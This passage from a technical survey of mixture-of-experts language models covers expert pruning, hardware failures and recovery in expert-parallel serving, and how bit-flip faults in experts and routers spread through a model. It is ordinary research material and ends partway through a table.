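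Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mosaic Pruning* that general text fails because it favours generalist experts, which contribute moderately to everything, over specialists that it seldom activates. Their method divides a varied sample into clusters of similar tokens and measures how well each expert alone reproduces the layer's output in each cluster. It then groups experts that perform similarly across clusters and keeps one from each group, alongside a core of generalists. Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 8.92% over earlier pruning methods on specialised tasks such as mathematics and code.

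### The protected ability can be narrower than a subject

Zhou and colleagues also tested a pruning method from *Less is MoE* that removes half the neurons inside every expert, so that no expert disappears entirely. They calibrated it either on GSM8K's school mathematics problems or on MBPP's short programs. These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Calibration data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
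| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (intact model) | 96.66 | 97.40 | 91.80 | 96.34 | 57.07 | 82.45 |
| GSM8K | 87.34 | 33.00 | 21.20 | 15.24 | 10.10 | 65.87 |
| MBPP | 63.84 | 39.20 | 61.00 | 65.85 | 11.62 | 66.73 |

GSM8K and MBPP show another double dissociation. In all six models, the version calibrated on each benchmark did better on that benchmark than the version calibrated on the other.

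The damage to scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, did not follow subject lines. Calibrating on school mathematics did not consistently protect these scores better than calibrating on programs. The version calibrated on programs scored higher in Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, while the version calibrated on mathematics scored 0.2 to 6.6 points higher in the other four models. The mathematics calibration protected something closer to skill at short word problems than to mathematical skill in general.

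Removing whole experts can have the same effect. *Less is MoE* removed half of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts, using the best criterion it tested and GSM8K as calibration data. The model's GSM8K score fell by half, from 35.9 to 18.0, but its score on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, fell almost to zero, from 13.0 to 0.7. In R1, by contrast, experts chosen on one set of mathematics problems also worked for others, though those sets were all competition problems of similar difficulty.

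### Which abilities fail first

Some abilities are easier to destroy than others, which can make general damage look specific to one subject. Zhou and colleagues zeroed a random quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons and also tested a version with half its experts removed by REAP. They list REAP's calibration data as general text and code.

| Test | Answer format | Intact | Random quarter of neurons zeroed | Half the experts removed by REAP |
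| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | written | 87.20 | 0.61 | 87.80 |
| MBPP (programming) | written | 88.00 | 0.00 | 85.20 |
| MATH-500 | written | 96.00 | 0.00 | 93.60 |
| GSM8K | written | 76.42 | 14.10 | 75.06 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | options | 83.43 | 71.40 | 46.43 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | options | 83.77 | 71.18 | 43.57 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | options | 69.20 | 57.00 | 56.00 |
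| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | options | 77.59 | 66.02 | 50.25 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | options | 70.32 | 56.43 | 61.17 |

The neurons were removed at random, so the low programming and mathematics scores do not show that the missing neurons were specialized for those subjects. The model failed those tests because they require long written answers, which is also why Qwen3 fails them when it loses its super experts. The randomly removed quarter of the neurons may have included some that the super experts need. That would also explain why other models did better after the same removal. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, still scored about 85% on HumanEval.

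REAP produced the opposite pattern. It left programming and mathematics nearly intact but badly damaged performance on the Chinese exams, so written tasks are not always the first to fail. But the score on GPQA, which also requires the model to write its answer, fell from 51.52 to 19.19. The losses were mostly in knowledge and Chinese, which a mixture of general text and code may not have represented well.

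The same pruning method can damage different abilities depending on the calibration data. Zhou and colleagues pruned half of Qwen3's expert neurons using their own method. When they calibrated on eleven kinds of text, the model scored 0.61% on HumanEval and kept 91% of its multiple-choice performance. When they used only the five kinds that involve written answers, those figures were 63.41% and 80%.

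Jaiswal and colleagues propose that removing the least important experts harms instruction following most, while knowledge and reasoning largely survive. They tested this by comparing pruned models given only a question with pruned models that also saw a few worked examples or received further training on following instructions. Both the examples and the training greatly reduced the losses, even with half or more of the experts removed. Examples in the prompt require no retraining, so they could also help a system already in use.

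If Jaiswal and colleagues are right, some damage that seems to affect every subject comes from losing one ability that every test requires. Hu and colleagues' results show signs of this. After random pruning left Qwen1.5-MoE with 40 of its 60 experts per layer, it scored 1.92% on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test where guessing gives about 50%. Lost knowledge alone wouldn't push the score that far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

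The intact model scored only 37.44 on MMLU in the same table, but 59.3 in *Less is MoE*. Its score rose to 55.60 after Mosaic Pruning removed ten experts per layer. Pruning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the test was probably measuring how the model phrased its answers. These multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of which subjects the pruning damaged.

### Parts that every task needs

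*Less is MoE* also reports damage that looks specific to mathematics but probably isn't. Zeroing the twelve neurons ranked as most important on GSM8K, out of 1.35 million in Qwen1.5-MoE's routed experts, reduced the GSM8K score from 35.9 to 0.8 and the MATH score from 13.0 to 1.1. The average on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7. The paper describes this as selective destruction of mathematical reasoning.

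However, programming scores fell from 28.6 to 10.7, even though the researchers had not used any programs to choose the neurons. These neurons are the twelve internal dimensions whose loss weakens the attention sink, as described earlier. The damage depended more on whether a test was written or multiple-choice than on whether it covered mathematics or another subject.

The researchers then looked for neurons that every task depends on. They ranked the neurons separately on eight tests covering knowledge, code, reasoning and mathematics, and took the top half for each. If the eight halves were unrelated, they would share about 0.4% of the neurons, but they shared 4.88%. Zeroing that shared group cut the score on knowledge tests from 59.8 to 1.7, far below guessing, and left the other scores at 0.2 or lower.

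The number of neurons zeroed can't explain this collapse. Zeroing a similar number of neurons that ranked in the bottom half for all eight tests left most scores unchanged, although MATH fell from 13.0 to 8.7.

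## What happens when the hardware that holds some experts fails?

The whole model stops unless the operators have prepared for the failure. A researcher who prunes a model chooses which experts to remove, but a processor failure removes whichever experts were stored there. It also breaks the exchange of data that all the other processors depend on, which does more harm than the loss of the weights.

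### Why one dead processor stops the rest

Large mixture-of-experts models don't fit on one processor. According to *Expert-as-a-Service* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, needs at least 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and efficient serving takes 320. Operators therefore spread the experts of each layer over many processors, which is called expert parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, so with 32 processors, each one holds eight experts from every layer.

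In every layer, the processors send each token's vector to the processors that hold its chosen experts, then send the experts' outputs back. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*, describe this as a barrier, because no token can enter the next layer until the outputs of all its chosen experts have returned. Mixtral has 32 layers, so producing one token involves 32 barriers.

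When a processor fails, the others wait at the next barrier for data that never arrives, or the communication software reports an error and shuts down. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, explain that the remaining processors can't carry on because serving programs fix the list of processors at startup. The location of each expert depends on that list, and so do the prerecorded sequences of GPU instructions that make serving fast. The usual remedy is to restart everything, which took 348 seconds in their test with DeepSeek-V3.

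Losing the weights alone would not stop the model. If the router picked eight of the 256 experts evenly at random, it would miss all eight lost experts in about 77% of layers for a given token. Over dozens of layers, nearly every token would be routed to a lost expert at least once. But the router could pick other experts instead, and tests suggest that this would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. The hardware failure affects more of the system than losing the experts alone would, because it spreads through the communication between processors.

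The simplest protection is to run several complete copies of the model on separate groups of processors. Anyscale, a company that makes software for computer clusters, describes a system that removes and rebuilds the affected group while the other groups keep serving. This contains the fault within a whole copy of the model rather than within a single expert. The extra copies also leave less memory for users' requests. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 in separate units of 16 GPUs, they found this memory shortage, and the system produced far fewer tokens per second than one large group did.

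### How often processors fail, and what is lost

Liu and colleagues recorded an average of 8.8 failures a week in a cluster of 4,096 GPUs. At that rate, a model running on 320 GPUs would fail about once every ten days. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher rate for another cluster, one failure per 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean about one a day on 320.

Most failures don't destroy any weights. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 weeks of records from an NVIDIA cluster that ran about 150 copies of various models, each on eight GPUs or fewer. The cluster had 5,762 restarts, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. In at least 4,443 restarts (77%), the serving program failed but the GPUs apparently kept working. The records show only two GPU hangs and one memory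 error that required a reset.

In most cases, the weights could probably have stayed in the GPU's memory, but the restart discarded and reloaded them. The researchers therefore had a separate program manage the weights, so that the weights stay in memory when the program using them stops. They also kept a second serving program on standby on the same GPUs. Together, these changes reduced recovery time to under seven seconds. Their cluster ran image models as well as language models, so the counts are not specific to mixture-of-experts models.

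### Recovering without a restart

ReviveMoE, a recovery system from Huawei, handles the loss of a single processor. Each program in the deployment sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and recovery begins when a heartbeat is missing or the hardware monitor reports a fault. The system pauses all the processors and moves the failed processor's requests elsewhere. It then sets up communication again without the failed processor and loads instructions that it had compiled in advance for this situation.

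It can deal with the lost experts in three ways:

- If another processor holds spare copies, the system sends the tokens there.
- If no spare exists, it can take a processor that was running attention and load the lost experts onto it from disk.
- It can run on without the lost experts by excluding them at the router, so that the next-best experts take their place.

Li and colleagues tested recovery with DeepSeek-V3 on 80 Huawei processors. A full restart took 83.1 seconds, even with the compiled instructions already saved. Recovery took 10.2 seconds in the best case and about 53 seconds when it included reloading experts from disk. Loading the weights took 40.6 of those 53 seconds.

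Recovering without the lost experts took almost exactly as long as switching to spare copies, because changing the router takes less than 50 milliseconds. Running without those experts saves the memory that spares would occupy but little or no recovery time.

Operators may also lose experts permanently by accident. Li and colleagues point out that operators usually copy the most-used experts to spread the load, so there may be only one copy of a rarely used expert. This could be dangerous in a model with super experts, because the router may use them less than average, and copying experts by use could easily leave one without a spare.

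### What the lost experts cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can keep running without some of its experts by barring DeepSeek-V3's router from choosing certain expert numbers and running ten tests. They barred the same numbers in every layer, which reasonably imitates a failed processor, since such a failure removes a share of the experts from each layer. Losing one of 32 processors corresponds to losing 1/32 of the experts.

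They chose which expert numbers to bar in two ways. The first was to space them evenly, for example by barring every second expert to remove half. For the second, meant as a worst case, they ran the model on sample questions for a test, counted how often the router chose each expert number, and barred the most-used numbers before running that test.

| Experts lost | Average of ten tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (continuing a passage) |
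| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.868 |
| 1/32, evenly spaced | 0.679 | 0.635 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| 1/8, evenly spaced | 0.668 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 1/4, evenly spaced | 0.641 | 0.534 | 0.791 | 0.832 |
| 1/2, evenly spaced | 0.631 | 0.523 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| 1/32, most used | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| 1/8, most used | 0.663 | 0.540 | 0.803 | 0.850 |
| 1/4, most used | 0.625 | 0.318 | 0.760 | 0.830 |
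| 1/2, most used | 0.542 | 0.111 | 0.584 | 0.741 |

Losing 1/32 of the experts hardly changes the average either way. Li and colleagues conclude that a deployment that spreads its experts over 32 or more processors can lose one of them with minimal loss of accuracy. With larger losses, the average can understate the damage to a particular task. Without the most-used quarter of the experts, the average falls by less than six points, but the GSM8K score falls by half.

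The rows for evenly spaced experts show how the damage spreads, because the same damaged model was run on all ten tests. Removing half the experts caused mild but general damage, lowering all ten scores. GSM8K accounts for 0.118 of the total loss of 0.521, which gives a damage index of 0.23, compared with 0.10 if the damage were spread evenly.

The rows for the most-used experts can't show this. Each test has its own list of most-used experts, so every score in those rows comes from a different damaged model. The model that scored 0.111 on GSM8K had lost the expert numbers that GSM8K uses most, and nobody gave that model the other nine tests. It may have lost only its mathematical ability, or most of its abilities. GSM8K is also the only one of the ten tests that requires a written answer, and written answers often fail first when a model is damaged generally.

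The "worst case" is also milder than its name suggests. Li and colleagues totaled the use of each expert number across all layers, but each layer has its own expert with that number. A number with a high total may be rarely used in many layers, so barring it everywhere removes some unimportant experts along with the important ones. Barring each layer's most-used experts would probably do more damage.

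The conclusion about losing one processor is therefore sound for these tests, but in nine of them the model only compares given answers. Such tests can miss much of the damage from losing a super expert, so losing a processor that held one could do far more harm than these averages suggest. Li and colleagues didn't test the model on long answers.

### Keeping spare copies instead

Sun and colleagues reject running without the lost experts. In their view, a model with an unreachable expert is no longer the model the operator meant to run, so service should resume only when every expert is available again. Their disagreement with Li and colleagues, who accept a slightly different model if its scores hold up, is partly about what counts as correct service. Requiring the original model avoids having to show that the changed one is good enough.

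To replace each lost expert, the EEP system first looks for a copy on the GPU that needs it, then on other GPUs. If it finds none, it fetches one from a backup in the machines' main memory, which takes up about 167.5 GB on each of four machines. EEP keeps the list of active GPUs in a table that the recorded GPU instructions read each time they run, so it can change the list without recording the instructions again.

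After one processor failed, the model paused for 11 seconds and then continued at reduced speed. It paused for another eight seconds when the repaired processor rejoined. Requests in progress when the processor failed were lost, and users had to resend them.

LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) reports another test of this approach, with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 GPUs and 256 spare experts. The interruption lasted 6.8 seconds when one GPU failed and 6.2 seconds when 16 did. The loss was in speed, with the model producing 5,552 tokens per second after one GPU failed and 2,825 after 16 failed. This slowdown affects all users, whatever subject they ask about.

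Tarragon, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the pause to a fraction of a second by running attention and experts on separate processors. This helps because experts are easier to recover than attention. An expert stores nothing about earlier tokens, so another copy can repeat its last calculation and get the same result. Attention relies on stored results for every earlier token in the conversation, which are lost if its processor fails.

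Zhang and colleagues estimate the pause in a system that has neither spare experts nor backups of these stored results. Suppose the failure happens in layer ℓ while the model is producing token i, and the model has L layers. If only the failed processor has to restart, the pause is roughly

expert processor: T + d

attention processor: T + L·p + [(i − 1)·L + ℓ]·d

where T is the time needed to start a replacement, p is the time per layer for reading the prompt, and d is the time per layer for producing one token. For Mixtral, they measured 18.5 seconds, 2.18 milliseconds and 0.85 milliseconds. If the failure happens at the thousandth token, an expert processor costs about 18.5 seconds and an attention processor about 46, because the model has to work through the whole answer again.

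Tarragon removes T from the expert case by keeping "shadow experts", inactive copies already loaded in the memory of other processors. If an expert processor doesn't reply in time, the system checks whether it is still running and, if not, sends the same data to a copy. It also continuously saves the stored attention results. In a test with Mixtral on 16 GPUs, a comparable system that restarted every processor stalled for about 64 seconds, while Tarragon stalled for 0.3 seconds when an expert processor failed and 0.4 seconds when an attention processor failed. Without failures, Tarragon's speed was within 2.8% of the other system's.

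Mixtral probably needs such copies more than DeepSeek-V3. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so if they are spread across eight processors, one failure removes an eighth of them. As described earlier, pruning even a carefully chosen quarter of its experts nearly halved its GSM8K score.

Liu and colleagues go furthest in treating experts like separate software services. In their system, the processors that run attention send requests directly to independent expert servers, with no fixed group that includes them all. If a server stops answering, the processors send the request to another server with a copy of the same expert. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 64 GPUs and disabled ten of them, one at a time. Speed fell by less than 2% during recovery, whereas two standard systems with expert parallelism had to stop. Li and colleagues object that direct requests are too slow on Huawei's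 processors, which is why ReviveMoE rebuilds the group.

These tests measured pauses and speed, and the researchers mostly assumed that the answers stayed the same. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) tested this assumption on a model for genetic sequences whose experts run on volunteers' devices, with two copies of each expert. When the researchers killed one device while the model was producing output, the system detected the failure within 112 milliseconds and sent three waiting requests to the copies. The model's outputs before and after the crash were identical to the last bit, including the router's choices.

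This is pure fault masking, and it carries the risk Gray described for mirrored disks, that nobody notices when the spare is gone. Tarragon therefore starts a replacement in the background after each failure, and EEP lets repaired processors rejoin.

Copies can also protect against a processor that has become slow, a fault ReviveMoE doesn't yet detect. One slow processor delays all the others because they wait for it at a barrier. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, a device running at a fifth of normal speed made each step take 2.36 times as long. Placing copies of its experts on a fast device removed the delay.

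### Experts on volunteers' computers

In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed training large models on thousands of home computers. They expected 5% to 20% of the computers to fail at least once a day, so their design could not wait for every expert to respond. If a chosen expert doesn't respond in time, the layer leaves it out without substituting another and scales up the weights of the remaining experts so that they sum to one.

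In one experiment, Ryabinin and Gusev trained a small language model with 256 experts in 16 layers. Four experts processed each input in each layer, and each expert failed to respond 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four experts responded in only 66% of cases, and an input had about one chance in 800 of passing through all 16 layers without a missing expert. The model still learned, and the failures slightly improved its results. Ryabinin and Gusev suggest that the failures worked like dropout and kept the model from memorising its small training text.

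Cheng and colleagues found with OLMoE that the same method of leaving experts out can ruin a model trained without it. Ryabinin and Gusev's model had used this method throughout training. It also lost different experts each time, so their experiments don't show what would happen if a particular expert disappeared permanently.

They expect this kind of training to produce experts with "overlapping specializations", so that others can compensate for one that fails. They didn't measure the overlap, but Jha and colleagues' later finding that dropout makes the loss of an expert less harmful is consistent with this expectation. Such overlap would help a model keep working after failures, but it would also make containment harder to observe, because no ability would depend on one expert alone.

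## What happens when an expert returns wrong output instead of none?

The router keeps selecting an expert that returns wrong output, and the error spreads to later layers and often to later tokens. When researchers introduce random errors into a model, average scores usually fall by only a few points, but one flipped bit can sometimes ruin an answer. Monitoring can easily miss such a fault because, unlike a dead processor, one that produces wrong numbers still sends its heartbeat signal on time.

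The router can't steer tokens away from a faulty expert because it scores the experts before any of them runs. Each score depends only on the token's vector and the router's own weights. An expert with ruined weights therefore gets the same score for a given vector as it did when it worked.

Wrong output can also do more damage than missing output. In the earlier example with four experts, expert 1 had a weight of 0.5 and an output of 2, and the intact layer added 1.3 to the residual stream. With expert 1 zeroed, the layer adds 0.3, an error of 1. If expert 1 returns −2 instead, the layer adds −0.7, an error of 2. If it returns 200, the layer adds 100.3, an error of 99. Zeroing an expert can't change the stream by more than the expert's contribution, but a corrupted output has no such limit. Experiments that zero or exclude an expert may therefore understate the harm it could do by malfunctioning.

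### How the error spreads

The error enters the residual stream of each token that uses the faulty expert. Attention computes vectors called keys and values from each token's stream so that later tokens can find and copy information, and these vectors can carry the error to those tokens.

Serving software keeps these keys and values in a store called the KV cache, so an error there outlasts the calculation that caused it. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in the caches of three dense models while the models answered ARC science questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, but the harm varied greatly by layer. In Phi-3.5-mini, which normally scores 85.20%, faults in layer 8 lowered accuracy to 82.50% and faults in layer 9 to 73.33%.

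The error can also spread through the model's output, because the model builds on what it has already written. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) show a solution to a mathematics problem in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer. In most of their tests on school mathematics, the wrong answers were similarly fluent, so a user might not notice the failure.

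Faults do much more harm at some tokens than at others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the answer, from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions, nearly all the answers were still correct, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that the sensitive tokens are often numbers used in a calculation.

Many errors fade before they reach the output. When a fault struck any of the first 29 layers of Phi-3.5-mini while the model was producing its first token, accuracy on ARC was between 81.26% and 82.21%, slightly higher than the 80.16% to 80.39% measured when a fault struck one of the last three layers. This fits the earlier result from OLMoE, where losing experts in the last layer did the most harm.

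### When an error changes a later router's choice

Later routers read the error too. A router gives expert i the score wᵢ·x, where x is the token's vector and wᵢ is that expert's row in the router's matrix. Suppose the router prefers expert i to expert j by a margin m:

m = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x

A fault in an earlier layer adds a disturbance δ to x. The margin becomes

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·(x + δ) = m − (wⱼ − wᵢ)·δ

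so the choice reverses when

(wⱼ − wᵢ)·δ > m

If the margin is 0.2 and the disturbance shifts the scores by 0.3 in favour of expert j, the margin becomes −0.1 and the router selects expert j.

For example, let wᵢ be (1, 0), wⱼ be (0, 1) and x be (0.7, 0.5). The scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so m is 0.2. A disturbance of (−0.1, 0.2) changes them to 0.6 and 0.7, which reverses the choice. A disturbance of (0.3, 0.3) is nearly twice as long but raises both scores equally, so the choice stays the same. Whether an error reverses the choice therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

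The derivation ignores normalisation, which rescales the stream before it reaches the router. The error changes the scaling factor, which multiplies every expert's score equally. This can change the margins between scores and the experts' weights, but not the order of the scores.

A reversal changes which experts run only if expert i was in the top k and expert j was not. Margins are usually smallest at that boundary. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, rounded OLMoE's weights to 4 bits, which adds a small error to almost every part of the model. On average, this replaced 0.53 of the eight experts chosen for a token in a layer. Most changes swapped the experts ranked eighth and ninth, and the top few hardly ever changed.

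Most of these changes came from errors that earlier parts of the model had put into the stream. Leaving the routers unrounded reduced the amount of change by only 20%. Rounding only the first two of OLMoE's 16 layers produced more than half as much change as rounding all of them, so the errors must have altered the routers' choices in many later layers.

### How much one expert can influence later routers

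Because the residual stream is a sum, a router's score is also a sum. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split each score into contributions from the token's starting vector, each earlier attention layer and each earlier expert. It keeps the normalisation factor fixed so that the contributions add up.

One study measured a component's influence on a router by the variance of the amounts it adds to the different experts' scores. A component that adds 0.3 to every score has a variance of zero and can't affect which experts the router chooses. In tests of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on short pieces of web text, the outputs of earlier experts usually influenced a router more than attention outputs did, except in the first few layers.

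A few experts have far more influence than the rest. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues subtracted the contribution of each layer 1 expert, one at a time, from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15. Subtracting expert 9's contribution rearranged the top-ranked experts in all three layers, while the other experts had only weak effects. Expert 14 in layer 4 also strongly influences later routers, but this influence disappeared when the researchers zeroed expert 9 in layer 1, and remained intact when they zeroed a different expert in that layer.

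Expert 9 in layer 1 is the expert that researchers barred from OLMoE in a test described earlier, with no measurable loss on nine tasks. A fault can therefore change routing through much of a model without making its answers noticeably worse. But some influential experts matter for performance. Expert 30 in layer 2, whose influence on routing grows through to the last layer, was one of the four experts that did the most harm to both meaning and grammar when overwritten with random numbers in *Bridging Brains and Models*.

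Choosing one wrong expert also seems to have little effect on later routing. Li and colleagues replaced the expert ranked eighth with the one ranked ninth, tenth or even last out of 64, and the overall pattern of influence on later layers hardly changed. But this pattern is an average over many tokens, so the routes of individual tokens could still have changed.

### How much damage comes from changed routing?

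An expert's wrong output can harm the model directly, by corrupting the residual stream, or indirectly, by sending tokens to the wrong experts. Researchers can separate these effects by recording how the damaged model routes tokens and making the intact model use the same routing. If misrouting causes the harm, the intact model should get worse too.

Sakthivel and colleagues did this with OLMoE. As a control, they replayed the intact model's choices through the same software and got exactly the original loss. In *EAC-MoE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two other models with weights rounded to 3 bits. The table gives the perplexities and the share of the total increase in loss caused by changed routing alone. OLMoE's perplexities are converted from its average loss.

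| Model | Bits per weight | Intact model | Intact weights, damaged model's routing | Damaged model | Share due to routing alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 4 | 9.74 | 9.77 | 10.63 | 2.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 3.84 | 4.17 | 4.65 | 43% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 3 | 6.51 | 6.76 | 7.17 | 39% |

Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that experts near the cutoff can replace each other, while Chen and colleagues consider wrong choices of expert a major cause of the damage. Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Rounding to 3 bits causes larger errors than rounding to 4. Chen and colleagues also copied the damaged model's router scores, which determine how much weight each expert gets, whereas the OLMoE test copied only the choice of experts. Mixtral uses two experts per token, so one wrong choice replaces half of them, but DeepSeekMoE uses six and gave a similar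 result.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) restored the original choices and weights in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It attributes 7% to 15% of the changes in the models' output decisions to routing at 4 bits, and 48% to 66% at 8 bits. Rounding is much finer at 8 bits, so routing may matter relatively more when errors are small. The 8-bit figure is less certain because some of those changes may come from exact ties between scores.

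### Random bit flips

A hardware error can change one number enormously, unlike rounding, which changes every weight a little. High-energy particles and ageing chips occasionally flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Huang and colleagues imitated this by flipping one bit at a random place in the model in each trial, and they ran ten trials per question.

The experiments simulated two kinds of fault. In a computation fault, a bit flip corrupts a number the model has just calculated, and does so only once. In a memory fault, the flip changes a stored weight, which corrupts every calculation that uses the weight until the model finishes its answer.

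The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. Computation faults at that bit lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%. With faults at any other bit, accuracy stayed above 80%.

Most of these experiments used dense models, but the researchers also compared the dense Phi-3.5-mini with Phi-3.5-MoE from the same series. They injected faults either while the model read the prompt or while it produced its first output token, which is the answer in these tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

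| Test and time of fault | Dense, intact | Dense, computation fault | Dense, memory fault | MoE, intact | MoE, computation fault | MoE, memory fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, reading the prompt | 85.20 | 84.08 | 83.82 | 90.43 | 89.13 | 89.77 |
| ARC, first output token | 85.20 | 81.76 | 84.34 | 90.43 | 87.84 | 90.01 |
| BoolQ, reading the prompt | 84.00 | 82.71 | 81.67 | 85.81 | 83.75 | 84.31 |
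| BoolQ, first output token | 84.00 | 79.35 | 83.11 | 85.81 | 81.94 | 85.02 |

Computation faults reduced performance by about the same amount in both models, an average of 2.6 points in the dense model and 2.5 in the mixture-of-experts model. Memory faults reduced it by an average of 1.4 points in the dense model but only 0.8 in the mixture-of-experts model.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to idle experts. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tests, and a damaged weight in an idle expert has no effect. Computation faults occur only in calculations the model performs, so they never fall in idle experts.

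The researchers call this masking, but the fault is only dormant, because no other part of the model makes up for the damaged expert. If the weight stays damaged, a later user may get a wrong answer even though the test question did not produce one.

Model size also confounds the comparison. The mixture-of-experts model has 41.9 billion parameters and the dense one has 3.8 billion, and one damaged weight may matter less in a larger model, whatever its design.

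Sun and colleagues got a different result with two models based on Llama 3.2. They flipped two bits in a weight at once, since the error correction in modern GPUs can repair a single flipped bit. The mixture-of-experts model lost slightly more of its accuracy than the dense one on multiple-choice tests, but it lost less on translation and on questions about a passage.

Their explanation follows the routes described above. The model uses two of its eight experts per token, so a faulty expert directly affects about a quarter of the tokens in a prompt. Attention then carries the error to other tokens, and later routers select different experts. A multiple-choice test ends at that point, but in a longer answer many of the new tokens don't use the faulty expert, so its influence weakens. This would make a fault in an expert less harmful than one in a dense network during long answers, the reverse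 of what happens when a model loses its super experts. But the fault in these trials struck a random weight, which would rarely be in a super expert.

### Why the router is sensitive but rarely hit

A damaged weight in an expert directly affects only the tokens that use that expert, but a damaged weight in a router can affect the routing of every token. If one entry in expert j's row of the router's matrix becomes enormous, expert j's score depends almost entirely on one coordinate of the token's vector. The router then picks expert j whenever that coordinate is positive, whatever the token is about, and never picks it when the coordinate is negative.

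Huang and colleagues report that a single error in a router can severely degrade performance. Random faults rarely hit a router, however, because routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router is a matrix of 128 rows and 2,048 columns, so the 48 routers have about 12.6 million weights, or 0.04% of the model.

Sun and colleagues injected memory faults only into the routers of their model while it translated text. The faults changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of trials, and in 47.4% of those (about 37% of all trials) the output changed by at least one token. The two scores for translation quality fell by only 2.1% and 1.8% on average, which suggests that severe damage is possible but not typical. An attacker can choose which faults to inject, however, so the router needs protection despite its small size.

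### Detecting wrong output

Checking an expert's calculations could make some silent faults detectable. Huang and colleagues test a checksum for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an expert's computation. Suppose the layer multiplies two token vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the weights 5 and 6. The results, 17 and 39, add up to 56. Adding the vectors first gives (4, 6), which multiplied by the same weights also gives 56. If the chip returned 40 instead of 39, the two totals would differ, exposing the error.

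Applying this check to about 31% of the multiplication work in the dense models tested prevented 80% to 90% of the loss in accuracy. But the check can't detect a damaged weight. If the 6 became a 7, the results would be 19 and 43, and both methods would give 62. Catching this would require comparing the weights with a record made while they were intact.

They also propose generating the first output token twice and starting again if the two copies differ. This caught 82.2% of the harmful computation faults and added 3.37% to the time before the first token appeared. This check too would usually miss a damaged weight, because the weight would produce the same wrong token both times.

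### Corrupting a single expert

Few experiments corrupt one expert and then test the model on unrelated tasks. *Bridging Brains and Models* comes closest. It overwrote each expert in OLMoE in turn, but tested only meaning and grammar, which nearly all language tasks need, rather than separate subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

Research on compression sometimes damages experts one at a time, but for a different purpose. *MODE* (2026), which studies models that process both text and images, does this to decide how many bits each expert gets. It rounds one expert's weights, leaves the rest of the model at full precision, and measures how much the model's output suffers when the rounded weights are applied only to text tokens or only to image tokens. The results resemble a damage table with one column for each kind of token, but they don't include scores on different tasks. They also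 don't show what happens when a faulty expert handles both kinds of token, because the expert keeps its intact weights for the other kind in each test.

Rounding degrades some experts more than others. *MxMoE* (2025) reports that it degrades expert 40 much more than expert 37, for example. Within expert 40, the final matrix, which reduces the result to the size of the residual stream, needs more precision than one of the earlier matrices. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the corresponding matrix was the most vulnerable part of the last layer in dense models.

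Which experts are most fragile depends on the type of error. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) concludes that coarse rounding does the most harm to experts that handle rare but important features, because their activations are weaker. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) studies analog chips, which store weights imprecisely as electrical conductances. It concludes that experts for common tokens are the most vulnerable, because they have larger weights and the noise grows with weight size. Both theories rely on a simplified model with a single layer of experts.

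The analog study also added noise to real models, but to many experts at once. The table shows OLMoE's average accuracy on eight tests at each noise level, where 1.0 is the level measured on an actual chip.

| Parts with noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 | Noise 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.17 | 63.17 | 63.17 |
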